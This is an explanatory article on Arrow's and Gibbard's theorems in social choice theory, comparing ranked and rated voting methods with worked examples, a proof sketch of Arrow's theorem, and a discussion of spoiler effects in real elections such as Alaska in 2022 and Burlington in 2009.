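# Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's theorem: what each says about ranked and cardinal voting

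## Ranked ballots, rated ballots and the two theorems in outline

Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's theorem are results in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgments into a collective decision. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1950, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard published his in 1973. Arrow asked whether a group can combine the known preferences of its members into one consistent ranking. Gibbard asked whether voters can decide how to vote without having to guess what everyone else will do. For three or more candidates, both found that the answer is no, under conditions many people would think modest.

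Both theorems come up often in arguments about election reform. Advocates of score voting and approval voting, in which voters rate candidates instead of ranking them, say that Arrow's theorem does not apply to these methods. Critics reply that Gibbard's theorem still does. Whether either side is right depends a good deal on what voters write on their ballots and how the ballots are counted.

### Methods that use rankings

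A voting method consists of a type of ballot and a rule that turns the ballots into a result. Social choice theorists call the full list of ballots, one per voter, a profile. The result may be a single winner, as in an election for mayor, or a complete ranking of the candidates, perhaps with ties. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a ranking, while Gibbard's concerns procedures that produce one outcome.

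On a ranked ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order. Eric Pacuit's survey *Voting Methods* opens with an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates and the common methods produce different winners.

| | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters | 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | D | B |
| Third | C | B | C | D |
| Fourth | D | D | A | A |

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. A wins here with 8 votes against 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. A plurality ballot records only the top of the voter's ranking, so plurality belongs with the ranked methods. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, likewise described all actual election procedures as working from voters' lists of preferences, though most of them need only part of the list.

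Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, starts from the same first preferences. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest first preferences drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. In the example, D drops out first, with no first preferences, and then C, with six. All six ballots go to B, who beats A by 13 to 8.

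The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last 0. B wins again, with 44 points to 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D.

Condorcet methods go back to Borda's contemporary and rival, the Marquis de Condorcet. The counters use the rankings to work out the result of a majority vote between each pair of candidates. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A candidate who beats every other is a Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet method elects that candidate if there is one. The methods differ in what they do when there is none. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the narrowest.

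So the same 21 rankings elect A under plurality, B under instant-runoff and Borda, and C under any Condorcet method, even though every vote is honest and correctly counted. These methods can disagree only when there are three or more candidates, because with two they all amount to a simple majority vote. Kenneth May proved a theorem in 1952 that gives a good reason to use majority vote in the two-candidate case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, majority vote is the only rule for choosing between two options that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds in the right direction when voters change their minds.

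### Methods that use ratings

On a rated ballot, the voter gives each candidate a score or grade on a common scale. In approval voting, the scale has two steps. Each voter approves of as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Score voting, or range voting, uses a longer scale, say 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins.

Majority judgment is a more recent proposal by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. Voters grade the candidates in words. Each candidate receives the median of her grades, which is the middle one when they are ordered from best to worst, and the candidate with the highest median wins. A further rule breaks ties.

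Anyone can read a ranking off a rated ballot, with ties where the scores are equal. But a ranking does not determine a rated ballot, as the 21 voters show. If each of them approves of her top two candidates, B wins with 16 approvals. If each approves only of her favorite, A wins, as under plurality. Suppose instead that the three voters in the first column approve of A, B and C, the five in the second approve of A and C, and the other thirteen approve only of their favorites. Then C wins with 14 approvals to 10 for B and 8 for A. The rankings are the same in all three cases, and all the ballots are consistent with them. The cases differ in where voters draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates, which a ranking does not record.

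Rated methods can also disagree with each other. Suppose three voters score two candidates from 0 to 10. Two give A a 6 and B a 5, and the third gives A a 0 and B a 10. B wins under score voting, by 20 points to 12, but A wins on medians, by 6 to 5. Every ranked method described above would also elect A, because two of the three voters prefer A. Score voting can therefore depart from majority rule even with two candidates. Its supporters may regard this as a merit, because the third voter's strong preference outweighs two mild ones.

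### Ordinal and cardinal information

Rankings are usually said to carry ordinal information and ratings cardinal information. Ordinal information is only the order of a voter's preferences, such as A over B and B over C. Cardinal information also includes the size of the gaps between the candidates. A voter who scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 ranks them in the same order as one who scores them at 10, 1 and 0, but the first would hardly mind getting B instead of A, and the second would mind very much.

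In the reform debate, "cardinal voting" is often used a little loosely for all rated methods. Score voting needs cardinal information because the counters add the numbers up, but majority judgment uses the median, which requires only that the grades have an order. *Majority judgment*, a summary of the case for the method by its advocates, describes the scale as a common language of ordinal grades, for example Great, Good, Average, Poor and Terrible. Great is better than Good, but nobody has to decide by how much.

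Arrow deliberately worked with orderings alone. One reason was practical. As Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) report in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, he observed that we can learn which of two options a citizen prefers by offering her the choice and seeing which she takes. He thought there was no comparably reliable way to learn how strongly she prefers it. His other reason was more fundamental. Economists call the value a person places on an outcome utility, and Arrow wrote in his 1951 book that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. On this view, even if each voter's strength of feeling were measurable, there would be no common unit for comparing one voter's gain with another's loss. The assumption that such a unit exists is called interpersonal comparability.

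Michael Morreau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), points out that Arrow overlooked an option between rankings and utilities. Voters could grade candidates on a shared scale where only the order of the grades matters. Such a ballot contains more than a ranking because it distinguishes a voter who thinks her first choice is excellent from one who thinks hers is merely the least bad, but it doesn't require adding utilities.

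### The majority cycle

The problem that led Arrow to his theorem requires only three voters and three candidates:

- Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Voter 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Voter 3 ranks them C, A, B.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. Voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. Condorcet published this discovery in 1785. It is often called the paradox of voting or a majority cycle.

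When a body decides by a series of two-way votes, a cycle lets whoever sets the agenda determine the outcome. If the chair puts A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. In each case the option that enters last wins. Arrow noted that deliberative bodies do proceed in roughly this way, and he thought he saw the paradox in recent proposals before Congress on federal aid to education, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

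Some methods never produce cycles. The Borda count gives each of the three candidates 3 points here, so they tie. Borda's method always yields an ordering, but it fails another of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Score voting also always yields an ordering, because it ranks candidates by their numerical totals. Suppose that voter 1 scores her candidates 10, 9 and 0 in order of preference, while voters 2 and 3 score theirs 10, 1 and 0. B then wins with 19 points, and A and C have 11 each. Two of the three voters still prefer A to B, but the scores provide a reason to override that majority if one voter's points are worth as much as another's.

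### What Arrow and Gibbard proved

Condorcet and Borda had each examined particular methods. Arrow, then a graduate student, instead wrote down conditions that a good method ought to meet and asked whether any method could meet them all. His theorem of 1950, in its now standard form, is that with three or more candidates, no rule that turns every possible profile of rankings into a collective ranking can respect the voters' unanimous preferences, order each pair of candidates solely by how the voters rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator.

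The requirement about pairs is the independence condition, formally the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and most of the controversy is about it. The example of the 21 voters shows its appeal. A wins under plurality, but if C withdraws, C's six supporters turn to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. C is therefore a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the others wins.

Arrow wanted a procedure that starts from "known individual tastes", so he took the voters' true rankings as given, and strategic voting plays no part in his theorem. The difficulty he found would remain even if every voter were honest and the authorities knew exactly how each one ranked the options, as long as they knew nothing more about the voters' preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took the theorem as a mathematical proof that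 populist democracy is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings are too poor a basis for satisfactory social choices. Sen's reading suits advocates of rated ballots better.

Gibbard dropped the assumption that anyone knows what the voters want. Voters can cast any ballot they like, and they may do better by misrepresenting their preferences. Under plurality, C's six supporters prefer B to A and can defeat A by voting for B. But B's seven supporters also prefer C to A, so they have the same reason to vote for C. If both groups switch, C gets seven votes, B gets six, and A wins with eight. Each group's best vote therefore depends on how it expects the other to vote.

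Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this guesswork is unavoidable in every procedure of any interest that does not involve chance. Any such procedure with three or more possible outcomes either lets one person secure whichever outcome she likes or leaves some voter, for some preferences she might have, without a vote that is best however the others vote. He proved this for game forms, which are procedures described only by the actions open to each participant and the outcome of each combination of actions. The actions can be scores, approvals or grades as well as rankings, which is why critics of rated voting cite Gibbard where Arrow's theorem may not apply.

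For ranked ballots, the result is called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that always pick exactly one winner and under which at least three candidates can win. Unless such a rule always elects one particular voter's favorite, there is some profile at which a voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The economist Mark Satterthwaite published his paper on the subject in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1975.

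## What Arrow's theorem says and how it is proved

Arrow's theorem is about social welfare functions, which are rules that take a ranking of the alternatives from each voter and return one ranking for the whole group. The alternatives may be candidates, policies or distributions of income. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the group looks for its rule before it knows what its members prefer, so the rule must return a ranking for every profile (combination of voters' rankings) that might occur.

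For any two candidates x and y, x Rᵢ y means that voter i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that she strictly prefers x. Arrow assumed that each voter's preferences are complete (x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x, or both, for any x and y) and transitive (x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z together imply x Rᵢ z). A relation with both properties is a weak ordering, which is a ranking that may contain ties. A profile is a list of such rankings, R₁ to Rₙ, one for each of the n voters. A social welfare function f assigns a collective relation R to each profile, and P is the strict part of R.

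There are 13 ways to rank three candidates: six without ties, six with one pair tied, and one with all three tied. Three voters can therefore produce 13³, or 2,197, profiles. A social welfare function assigns one collective ranking to each profile, so there are 13 to the power of 2,197 possible functions, far too many for anyone to examine one by one.

### The five conditions

Julian Blau pointed out in 1957 that Arrow had not stated his theorem quite correctly, and Arrow revised the conditions in the 1963 edition of his book. Textbooks have since settled on these five:

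- Unrestricted domain: f returns a result for every list of n weak orderings of the candidates.
- Social ordering: the result R is always a weak ordering.
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every voter i, then x P y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter d such that, in every profile and for all candidates x and y, x P y whenever d strictly prefers x to y.
- Independence: if every voter orders x and y the same way in one profile as in another, then f orders x and y the same way in both.

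Unrestricted domain and social ordering together rule out majority voting on each pair of candidates. If three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and this cycle is not a ranking. Weak Pareto applies only when all the voters agree about a pair.

Non-dictatorship is much weaker than the principle of one person, one vote, since it allows a rule under which one voter gets her way on all but one pair of candidates. The word "dictator" can also mislead, because the definition requires only that the voter's strict preferences always match the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, a man with no opinions who adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side, so he is a dictator by Arrow's definition although he leads nobody. Unrestricted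 domain removes most of this oddity, because the dictator must then prevail even in profiles where all the other voters disagree with her.

Independence restricts how a method's results can differ between profiles. In the cycle above, voter 1 prefers A to C, while voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The same is true if the three voters' rankings are B-A-C, C-A-B and B-C-A, so independence requires the same collective order of A and C in both profiles. The Borda count violates independence because A and C tie with 3 points each in the first profile, but C leads A by 3 points to 2 in the second. People disagree about whether a good method should satisfy independence, but Arrow's proof relies on it at every stage.

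### The theorem

Arrow's theorem states that with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. Equivalently, any function that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, compares Arrow's theorem with May's theorem. Pareto and independence single out dictatorship for three or more options, just as May's conditions single out majority vote for two. In Grossi's version, voters submit rankings without ties, which makes the conclusion sharper because the collective ranking then has no ties either and is identical to the dictator's.

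The five conditions conflict only as a set. A group that is willing to give up any one of them can have the other four:

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority vote on each pair, for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences |
| Social ordering | Majority vote on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | Always rank the candidates alphabetically |
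| Non-dictatorship | Always copy voter 1's ranking |
| Independence | The Borda count |

Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes them less the further they are from her favorite on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. With only two candidates, simple majority vote meets all five conditions.

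### How power over one pair spreads to every pair

The proof concerns which groups of voters can determine the outcome. A group is decisive for x over y if x ranks above y in the result whenever all its members prefer x to y, however the other voters rank the two. A group is called simply decisive if this holds for every pair of candidates, in either order. A dictator is a decisive group with one member.

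Under a weaker notion, a group is almost decisive for x over y if x comes out above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits the stronger notion to Arrow and the weaker to Amartya Sen. Goldman (1998), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, reproduces Sen's proof, which uses both.

Suppose that f satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence. By independence, the collective order of x and y depends only on how the voters order those two. If in one profile every member of a group prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the collective order places x above y, then it also places x above y in every other profile where the voters divide this way. The group is then almost decisive for x over y.

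Let G be a group that is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any third candidate. By unrestricted domain, f is defined on the following profile. Every member of G ranks x first, y second and z third. Everyone else ranks y above both x and z, and may order x and z in any way.

- x comes out above y, because G is almost decisive for x over y.
- y comes out above z by weak Pareto, because every voter prefers y to z.
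- x therefore comes out above z, because the collective ranking is transitive.

The voters outside G could rank x and z either way, and by independence nothing else in the profile affects how society ranks the two. So G is decisive for x over z, whether or not the other voters oppose it.

A similar profile replaces x with z in the pair. Let every member of G rank z first, x second and y third, and let everyone else rank both z and y above x. By weak Pareto, z comes out above x. As before, x comes out above y. So z comes out above y however the voters outside G order the two, and G is decisive for z over y.

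Each of these arguments replaces one candidate in the pair. Using them in turn extends G's power from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, y over x, z over x and z over y, and finally back to x over y, where G now prevails whether or not the others oppose it. The same arguments cover any further candidates. A group that is almost decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for all pairs. Grossi calls this the contagion lemma, and *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls it field expansion.

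The lemma is surprising because none of the five conditions requires a rule to treat all pairs of alternatives alike. It rules out any division of power by subject in which some voters can settle one question against all opposition and other voters can settle another.

The proof is now almost complete for two voters, the case Arrow kept to in 1950 for simplicity. If the two disagree about some pair and one voter's preference prevails, that voter is almost decisive for the pair and hence a dictator. So if there is no dictator, every disagreement must end in a tie. Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and voter 2 ranks them C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so A comes out above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, and A must therefore come out above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those two must tie, which is a contradiction.

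### How a decisive group shrinks to one voter

With more voters, the proof starts from the whole electorate, which is decisive by weak Pareto, and looks for smaller and smaller decisive groups within it. Take any decisive group S with at least two members. Split it into two parts, S1 and S2, with at least one voter in each, and consider this profile:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
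| S1 | x | y | z |
| S2 | z | x | y |
| All other voters | y | z | x |

All members of S prefer x to y, so x comes out above y. What remains open is the position of z.

If the social ranking places x above z, it matches the preference of S1 even though all other voters, those in S2 and those outside S, prefer z to x. S1 is therefore almost decisive for x over z, and by the contagion lemma it is decisive.

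If the collective ranking does not place x above z, then it places z at least level with x, because it is complete. Since x is above y, transitivity puts z above y. Only the members of S2 prefer z to y, so S2 has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive.

The profile in the table is the majority cycle again, with groups in place of single voters. If each of the three groups has less than half the votes, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and no ranking can agree with all three. Since S is decisive, the ranking must put x above y and go against one of the other two majorities. Either way, it follows a single group's preference over that of the rest of the electorate. Majority voting avoids this outcome only because it produces a cycle instead of a consistent ranking.

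So either S1 or S2 is a smaller decisive group, and it can be split again in the same way until only one voter is left. If each split halves the group, this takes at most five splits for the 21 voters of the earlier example and at most 27 for an electorate of 100 million. The last voter is decisive alone, which makes her a dictator, so f violates the fifth condition.

The argument needs a finite electorate, because with infinitely many voters the splitting might never reach an individual. Smith (2005), in *The voting impossibilities of Arrow, Gibbard & Satterthwaite, and Young*, credits Peter Fishburn with showing that the theorem depends on this assumption. The reason is clear in Grossi's version of the proof, where the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. This means that the whole electorate is decisive, a group is decisive exactly when the voters outside it are not, and the overlap of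 two decisive groups is also decisive. If the electorate is finite, some single voter must belong to every decisive group and be decisive on her own, but an infinite electorate may have no such voter.

### Rankings as input

The theorem covers only rules whose input is a profile of rankings, which excludes score voting and approval voting.

Arrow had sincere preferences in mind, but his proof works equally well if voters misreport them, in which case the theorem applies to the rankings they submit. Gibbard later used Arrow's theorem to prove his own theorem about strategic voting.

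Arrow's theorem covers plurality because a function can ignore part of its input. Grossi defines plurality as a scoring rule that gives one point for a first place and none for any other place. If voters vote for their favorites, their rankings determine the totals, and the totals rank the candidates. Arrow accordingly wrote that "neither plurality voting nor any scheme of proportional representation" removes the paradox of voting.

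In the election with 21 voters, A led B by 8 votes to 7 under plurality. If C's six supporters, whose ranking was C-B-D-A, move B up to first place, B has 13 votes and finishes above A. The six already preferred B to A, so no voter has changed her preference between those two. Plurality therefore violates independence. It can also violate weak Pareto when candidates are ranked by vote totals. If A is every voter's favorite, B and C tie with no votes, even if everyone prefers B to C.

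### Rules that only pick a winner

Because Arrow's theorem is about complete rankings, some further step is necessary before it applies to a rule that only names a winner.

One way to turn any winner-picking rule into a social welfare function, described by both Grossi and Smith, is to find the winner, remove that candidate from all the ballots, and repeat with the rest until every candidate is ranked. Applied to plurality and the 21 voters, this method puts A first. With A gone, C beats B by 11 votes to 10. With C gone too, B beats D by 21 to 0. The ranking is A, C, B, D, which differs from the ranking by vote totals. Repeated plurality always respects weak Pareto, because a candidate whom every voter ranks below some remaining rival has no first preferences. Arrow's theorem then implies that it violates independence.

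Smith offers this as a theorem about single-winner methods but finds it unsatisfying. Someone who wants only a winner has little reason to care whether a ranking constructed in this way satisfies independence. He proposes another version, in which the rule names a winner and a loser and the order of the candidates can remain implicit. But he requires that if a is not below b and b is not below c, then a is not below c, and that no two candidates are each below the other. A relation with these properties is already a ranking with ties, so he assumes almost as much as Arrow did.

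A better way to connect the theorem with elections is to ask what happens when the list of candidates changes. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility mainly to two requirements on choices. Independence, in this form, requires that the choice not depend on voters' preferences about unavailable options. Fixity requires that the choice from every list follow from one collective preference relation, which stays the same whatever is available.

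If the counters run a new plurality election for each list of candidates, plurality meets this form of independence, because they use only preferences among the candidates on that list. But it violates fixity, because the 21 voters elect A from the full list and B once C has withdrawn. No single ranking can produce both results, since it would have to place A above B and B above A. Plurality therefore fails either independence or fixity, depending on how we describe it.

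Someone who only wants to pick a winner in a single election with a fixed list of candidates can reject the demand for a collective ranking without contradicting herself. The theorem is a problem for her if she also thinks the winners from different lists should be consistent with one another.

### The same result from weaker conditions

Arrow's original 1950 list of conditions had monotonicity and non-imposition in place of weak Pareto. Monotonicity, which he called the positive association of social and individual values, requires that if a candidate rises in some voters' rankings and nothing else changes, she stays above every candidate she was already above in the rule's ranking. Non-imposition requires that for any candidates x and y, the rule ranks x strictly above y for at least one profile, so that no pair's order is fixed in advance.

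Arrow derived the Pareto condition from non-imposition, monotonicity and independence. By non-imposition, x comes out above y in some profile. If x is then moved to the top of every ballot in that profile, x stays above y by monotonicity, and every voter now prefers x to y. By independence, x must therefore come out above y whenever all voters prefer x to y.

The modern version assumes weak Pareto, so it does not need monotonicity and also applies to non-monotonic methods, some of which are in use. Grossi gives an example with 25 voters and a runoff between the two leading candidates. A candidate wins the runoff by 17 votes to 8. When two voters move her up in their rankings, a different opponent reaches the runoff, and she loses by 13 to 12. Instant-runoff voting with three candidates works in the same way.

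Weak Pareto can also be replaced by something weaker. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that every non-null social welfare function satisfying unrestricted domain, independence and non-imposition has either a dictator or an inverse dictator (as reported in Tanaka 2003, *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*). A function is null if it declares all candidates tied in every profile. A voter is an inverse dictator if the collective ranking always places y above x when she strictly prefers x to y.

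Wilson's theorem shows that the Pareto condition excludes only fixed orders, permanent ties and inverse dictators. No one would propose any of these as a voting method, so a reformer gains nothing by giving up the condition.

Unrestricted domain is also stronger than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a typical proof needs only three alternatives that the voters might rank in any way. Arrow showed how easily this can happen, even among people who care only about their own consumption. In his example, two people share ten units of each of two goods. The first person may receive 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. More of one good always means less of the other, so either person might rank the three distributions in any order, and the impossibility follows. The impossibility does not follow with a single good, because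 each person prefers more of it and the rankings are therefore known in advance.

### Relaxing transitivity

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticized the condition of social ordering, objecting that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow answered in 1963 that transitivity makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. Without transitivity, the order in which votes are held can determine the result, as the majority cycle shows.

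Charles Plott later found that path independence requires less than Arrow had assumed. It is enough that the group's strict preferences are transitive; its ties need not be transitive. The group may then rank A above B while ranking both level with C.

Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. For example, one rule puts x above y only if every voter prefers x to y, and otherwise declares the two tied. It satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and with two or more voters it has no dictator. In the two-voter profile that led to a contradiction above (A-B-C and C-A-B), this rule puts A above B and leaves C tied with both, which is inconsistent as a ranking but allowed by the weaker requirement.

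Sen did not think people would find such a rule attractive, and Gibbard proved that the alternatives are no better. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014) presents a result he wrote up in 1969 in response to Frederic Schick's proposal to give up transitive ties. Any rule that meets the remaining conditions is what Gibbard called a liberum veto oligarchy, after each deputy's right to block a decision in the old Polish parliament. Such a rule has a unique group of voters, the oligarchs, who decide any issue on which they all agree. If they disagree about two options, the result is a tie, even if every other voter takes the same side.

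An oligarchy of any size is unsatisfactory. If it has one member, she is a dictator. If it has a few, the other voters' preferences matter only when at least one oligarch is indifferent. If every voter belongs to it, as under the unanimity rule above, a single dissenter can turn any decision into a tie.

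## What the independence condition demands of ranked methods

The economist Eric Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that almost every ranked method in use violates independence, and that almost every one meets Arrow's other conditions, apart from small exceptions. How serious the violation is depends on what independence rules out. Reformers usually explain independence in terms of spoilers, saying that a losing candidate should not be able to change who wins, which is slightly different from Arrow's condition.

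### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's condition compares profiles in which the candidates are the same but the voters' opinions differ. A complaint about spoilers holds the voters' opinions fixed and compares the result when C stands with the result when C does not. A method is spoiler-free if removing a losing candidate never changes the winner.

Both requirements are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, note that Arrow and the mathematician John Nash each gave this name to an axiom, and that the two axioms are not equivalent. Nash's axiom is the one about dropping candidates. It resembles a rule of individual choice that people often illustrate with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

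Some of the confusion goes back to Arrow's book. To motivate his condition, he imagined a candidate dying after the voters have handed in their rankings. He thought the counters should strike the dead candidate's name from every ballot and choose among the survivors using the remaining rankings. Otherwise the result would depend on "whether a candidate died before or after the date of polling". But the voters' preferences don't change in this example, so it involves only one profile, while Arrow's condition compares two. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman defended Arrow in 1991.

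Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, offer a reading on which the example makes sense. After the death, the counters could erase the candidate's name and recount the shortened ballots, or they could keep the original count and pass over the dead candidate. Another of Arrow's examples shows that these procedures can give different results. Two voters rank four candidates A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them C, D, A, B. Under the Borda count, A leads C by 7 points to 5. If B dies and the counters pass over her, A still leads by 7 to 5. If they erase her name and recount, A and C tie with 4 points each.

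In his story, Arrow recommends the recount, but his formal framework can represent only passing over the dead candidate, because its list of candidates never changes. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that he may have had a stronger condition in mind, which covers any two elections in which both A and B stand, whoever else is on the ballot. They prove that a method meets this condition exactly when recounting and passing over the dead candidate always give the same result.

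Arrow's condition does not make a method spoiler-free on its own. For example, a rule that copies voter 1's ranking when three candidates stand and voter 2's when two stand meets the condition for any fixed list of candidates. Yet if a losing candidate withdraws, the decision can pass from voter 1 to voter 2 and the winner can change. Maskin avoids this problem by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. This suits plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count, because a candidate at the bottom of every ballot does not affect how the others finish under these methods. For such methods, Arrow's condition does exclude spoilers, since moving one candidate to the bottom of every ballot does not change how any voter orders the others.

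Conversely, Arrow's theorem implies that a spoiler-free ranked rule has a dictator if it picks exactly one winner from every list of candidates and always respects a unanimous preference in a two-way race. The proof places A above B if A wins when only those two stand. These two-way results cannot form a cycle, because the winner of a three-way race among the candidates in the cycle would then lose to one of her rivals once the other withdrew. The results therefore form a ranking. Each result depends only on how the voters order the two candidates concerned, so Arrow's theorem applies and the rule has a dictator. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) concludes directly from Arrow's theorem that every reasonable rule is open to spoilers. This is correct for ranked rules, but it needs the extra step of building a ranking from the two-way results.

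### How Borda and instant-runoff fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which the Borda count violates Arrow's condition with only three voters. One of them changes her ballot:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
| Voter 2 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Voter 3 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Points for A | 7 | 7 |
| Points for B | 8 | 6 |

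Voter 1 ranks A above B on both ballots, and the other two voters rank B above A throughout. Independence therefore requires the same collective order of A and B in both cases, but B wins before the change and A wins after it. Only voter 1's reported ranking of B relative to C and D has changed. The second profile also contains a spoiler effect, since B would beat A by two votes to one if C and D both withdrew.

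Instant-runoff voting fails in a different way. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

| | 40 voters | 35 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | B | A |
| Third | C | A | C |

B has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated. B's 25 ballots pass to A, who beats C by 65 to 35. If C had withdrawn before the election, C's 35 supporters would have gone to B, who would have beaten A by 60 to 40, so C is a spoiler. The method also violates Arrow's condition. If C's supporters move C to last place and still rank B above A, B has 60 first preferences and wins at once, although no voter has changed their order of A and B. Maskin uses these figures in an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, with Donald Trump as A, John Kasich as B and Marco Rubio as C.

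This has happened in real elections, though rarely in American ones. In August 2022 Alaska used instant-runoff voting in a special election for the US House, and the Democrat Mary Peltola defeated two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) shows that Begich would have won if Palin had not stood. Palin would have lost to either of the others head-to-head. Holliday and Pacuit describe a similar case in Burlington, Vermont, where Bob Kiss won the mayoral election of 2009. The ballots show that majorities preferred Andy Montroll to every other candidate, and Montroll would have won if the Republican Kurt Wright had not stood.

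### Why Condorcet methods have spoilers only in cycles

In the example with 100 voters, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. B is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet method elects her, and would still elect her if A or C withdrew, because a candidate who beats all her rivals also beats those who remain. Under a Condorcet method, a loser's withdrawal can therefore change the winner only if there is no Condorcet winner. If no two candidates tie head-to-head, the lack of a Condorcet winner means there is a majority cycle.

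When there is a cycle, every ranked method that decides two-way races by majority vote has spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit give a short proof. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A head-to-head. Whoever wins the three-way race would lose to one of the other two if the third candidate withdrew. If the method elects A, for instance, B is a spoiler, because C would beat A without B in the race. With more candidates, the withdrawal of some group of losers would change the winner. Leaving head-to-head ties aside, Condorcet methods therefore have spoilers only in elections where plurality, instant-runoff and Borda have them too. Those three methods also have spoilers in some elections without a cycle.

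Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. If the voters are arranged from left to right by their favorite candidates, the middle voter's favorite beats any candidate further left, because she and all the voters to her right prefer him, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning he beats any candidate further right, so he is the Condorcet winner. The remaining preferences are still single-peaked after he is removed, so repeating the argument produces a complete majority ranking.

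The 100 voters have single-peaked preferences, with A on the left, B in the center and C on the right. Voters in the center favor B, but instant-runoff voting eliminates her first because the fewest voters rank her first. Single-peaked preferences therefore protect Condorcet methods from spoilers, but not instant-runoff voting.

The result can fail with an even number of voters. For example, two voters with the rankings C-A-B and B-C-A have single-peaked preferences along the line B, C, A. Majority voting ties B with both A and C but puts C above A, which is not a consistent ranking. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how to avoid this by adding a "phantom" voter, a fixed ballot that is single-peaked along the same line and makes the total odd. How often real preferences come close to being single-peaked is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites work by Christian List and colleagues,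 who found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern.

### What Campbell and Kelly proved

In 1995, Maskin published a result about rules that satisfy independence and the Pareto condition and that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. He did not require these rules to produce a transitive ranking in every profile. He proved, for an odd number of voters, that every such rule fails to produce one wherever majority rule on pairs fails, and that every such rule other than majority rule also fails in some profile where majority rule succeeds. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly reached the same conclusion in *A simple characterization of majority rule* (2000) from weaker axioms and for both odd and even numbers of voters. Their theorem is about when rules produce transitive rankings, though people often cite it as proof that Condorcet methods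 have fewer spoilers than any other ranked method.

This theorem covers only rules that satisfy independence, so it compares them only on how well they avoid intransitive results. It excludes Borda and instant-runoff because they violate independence.

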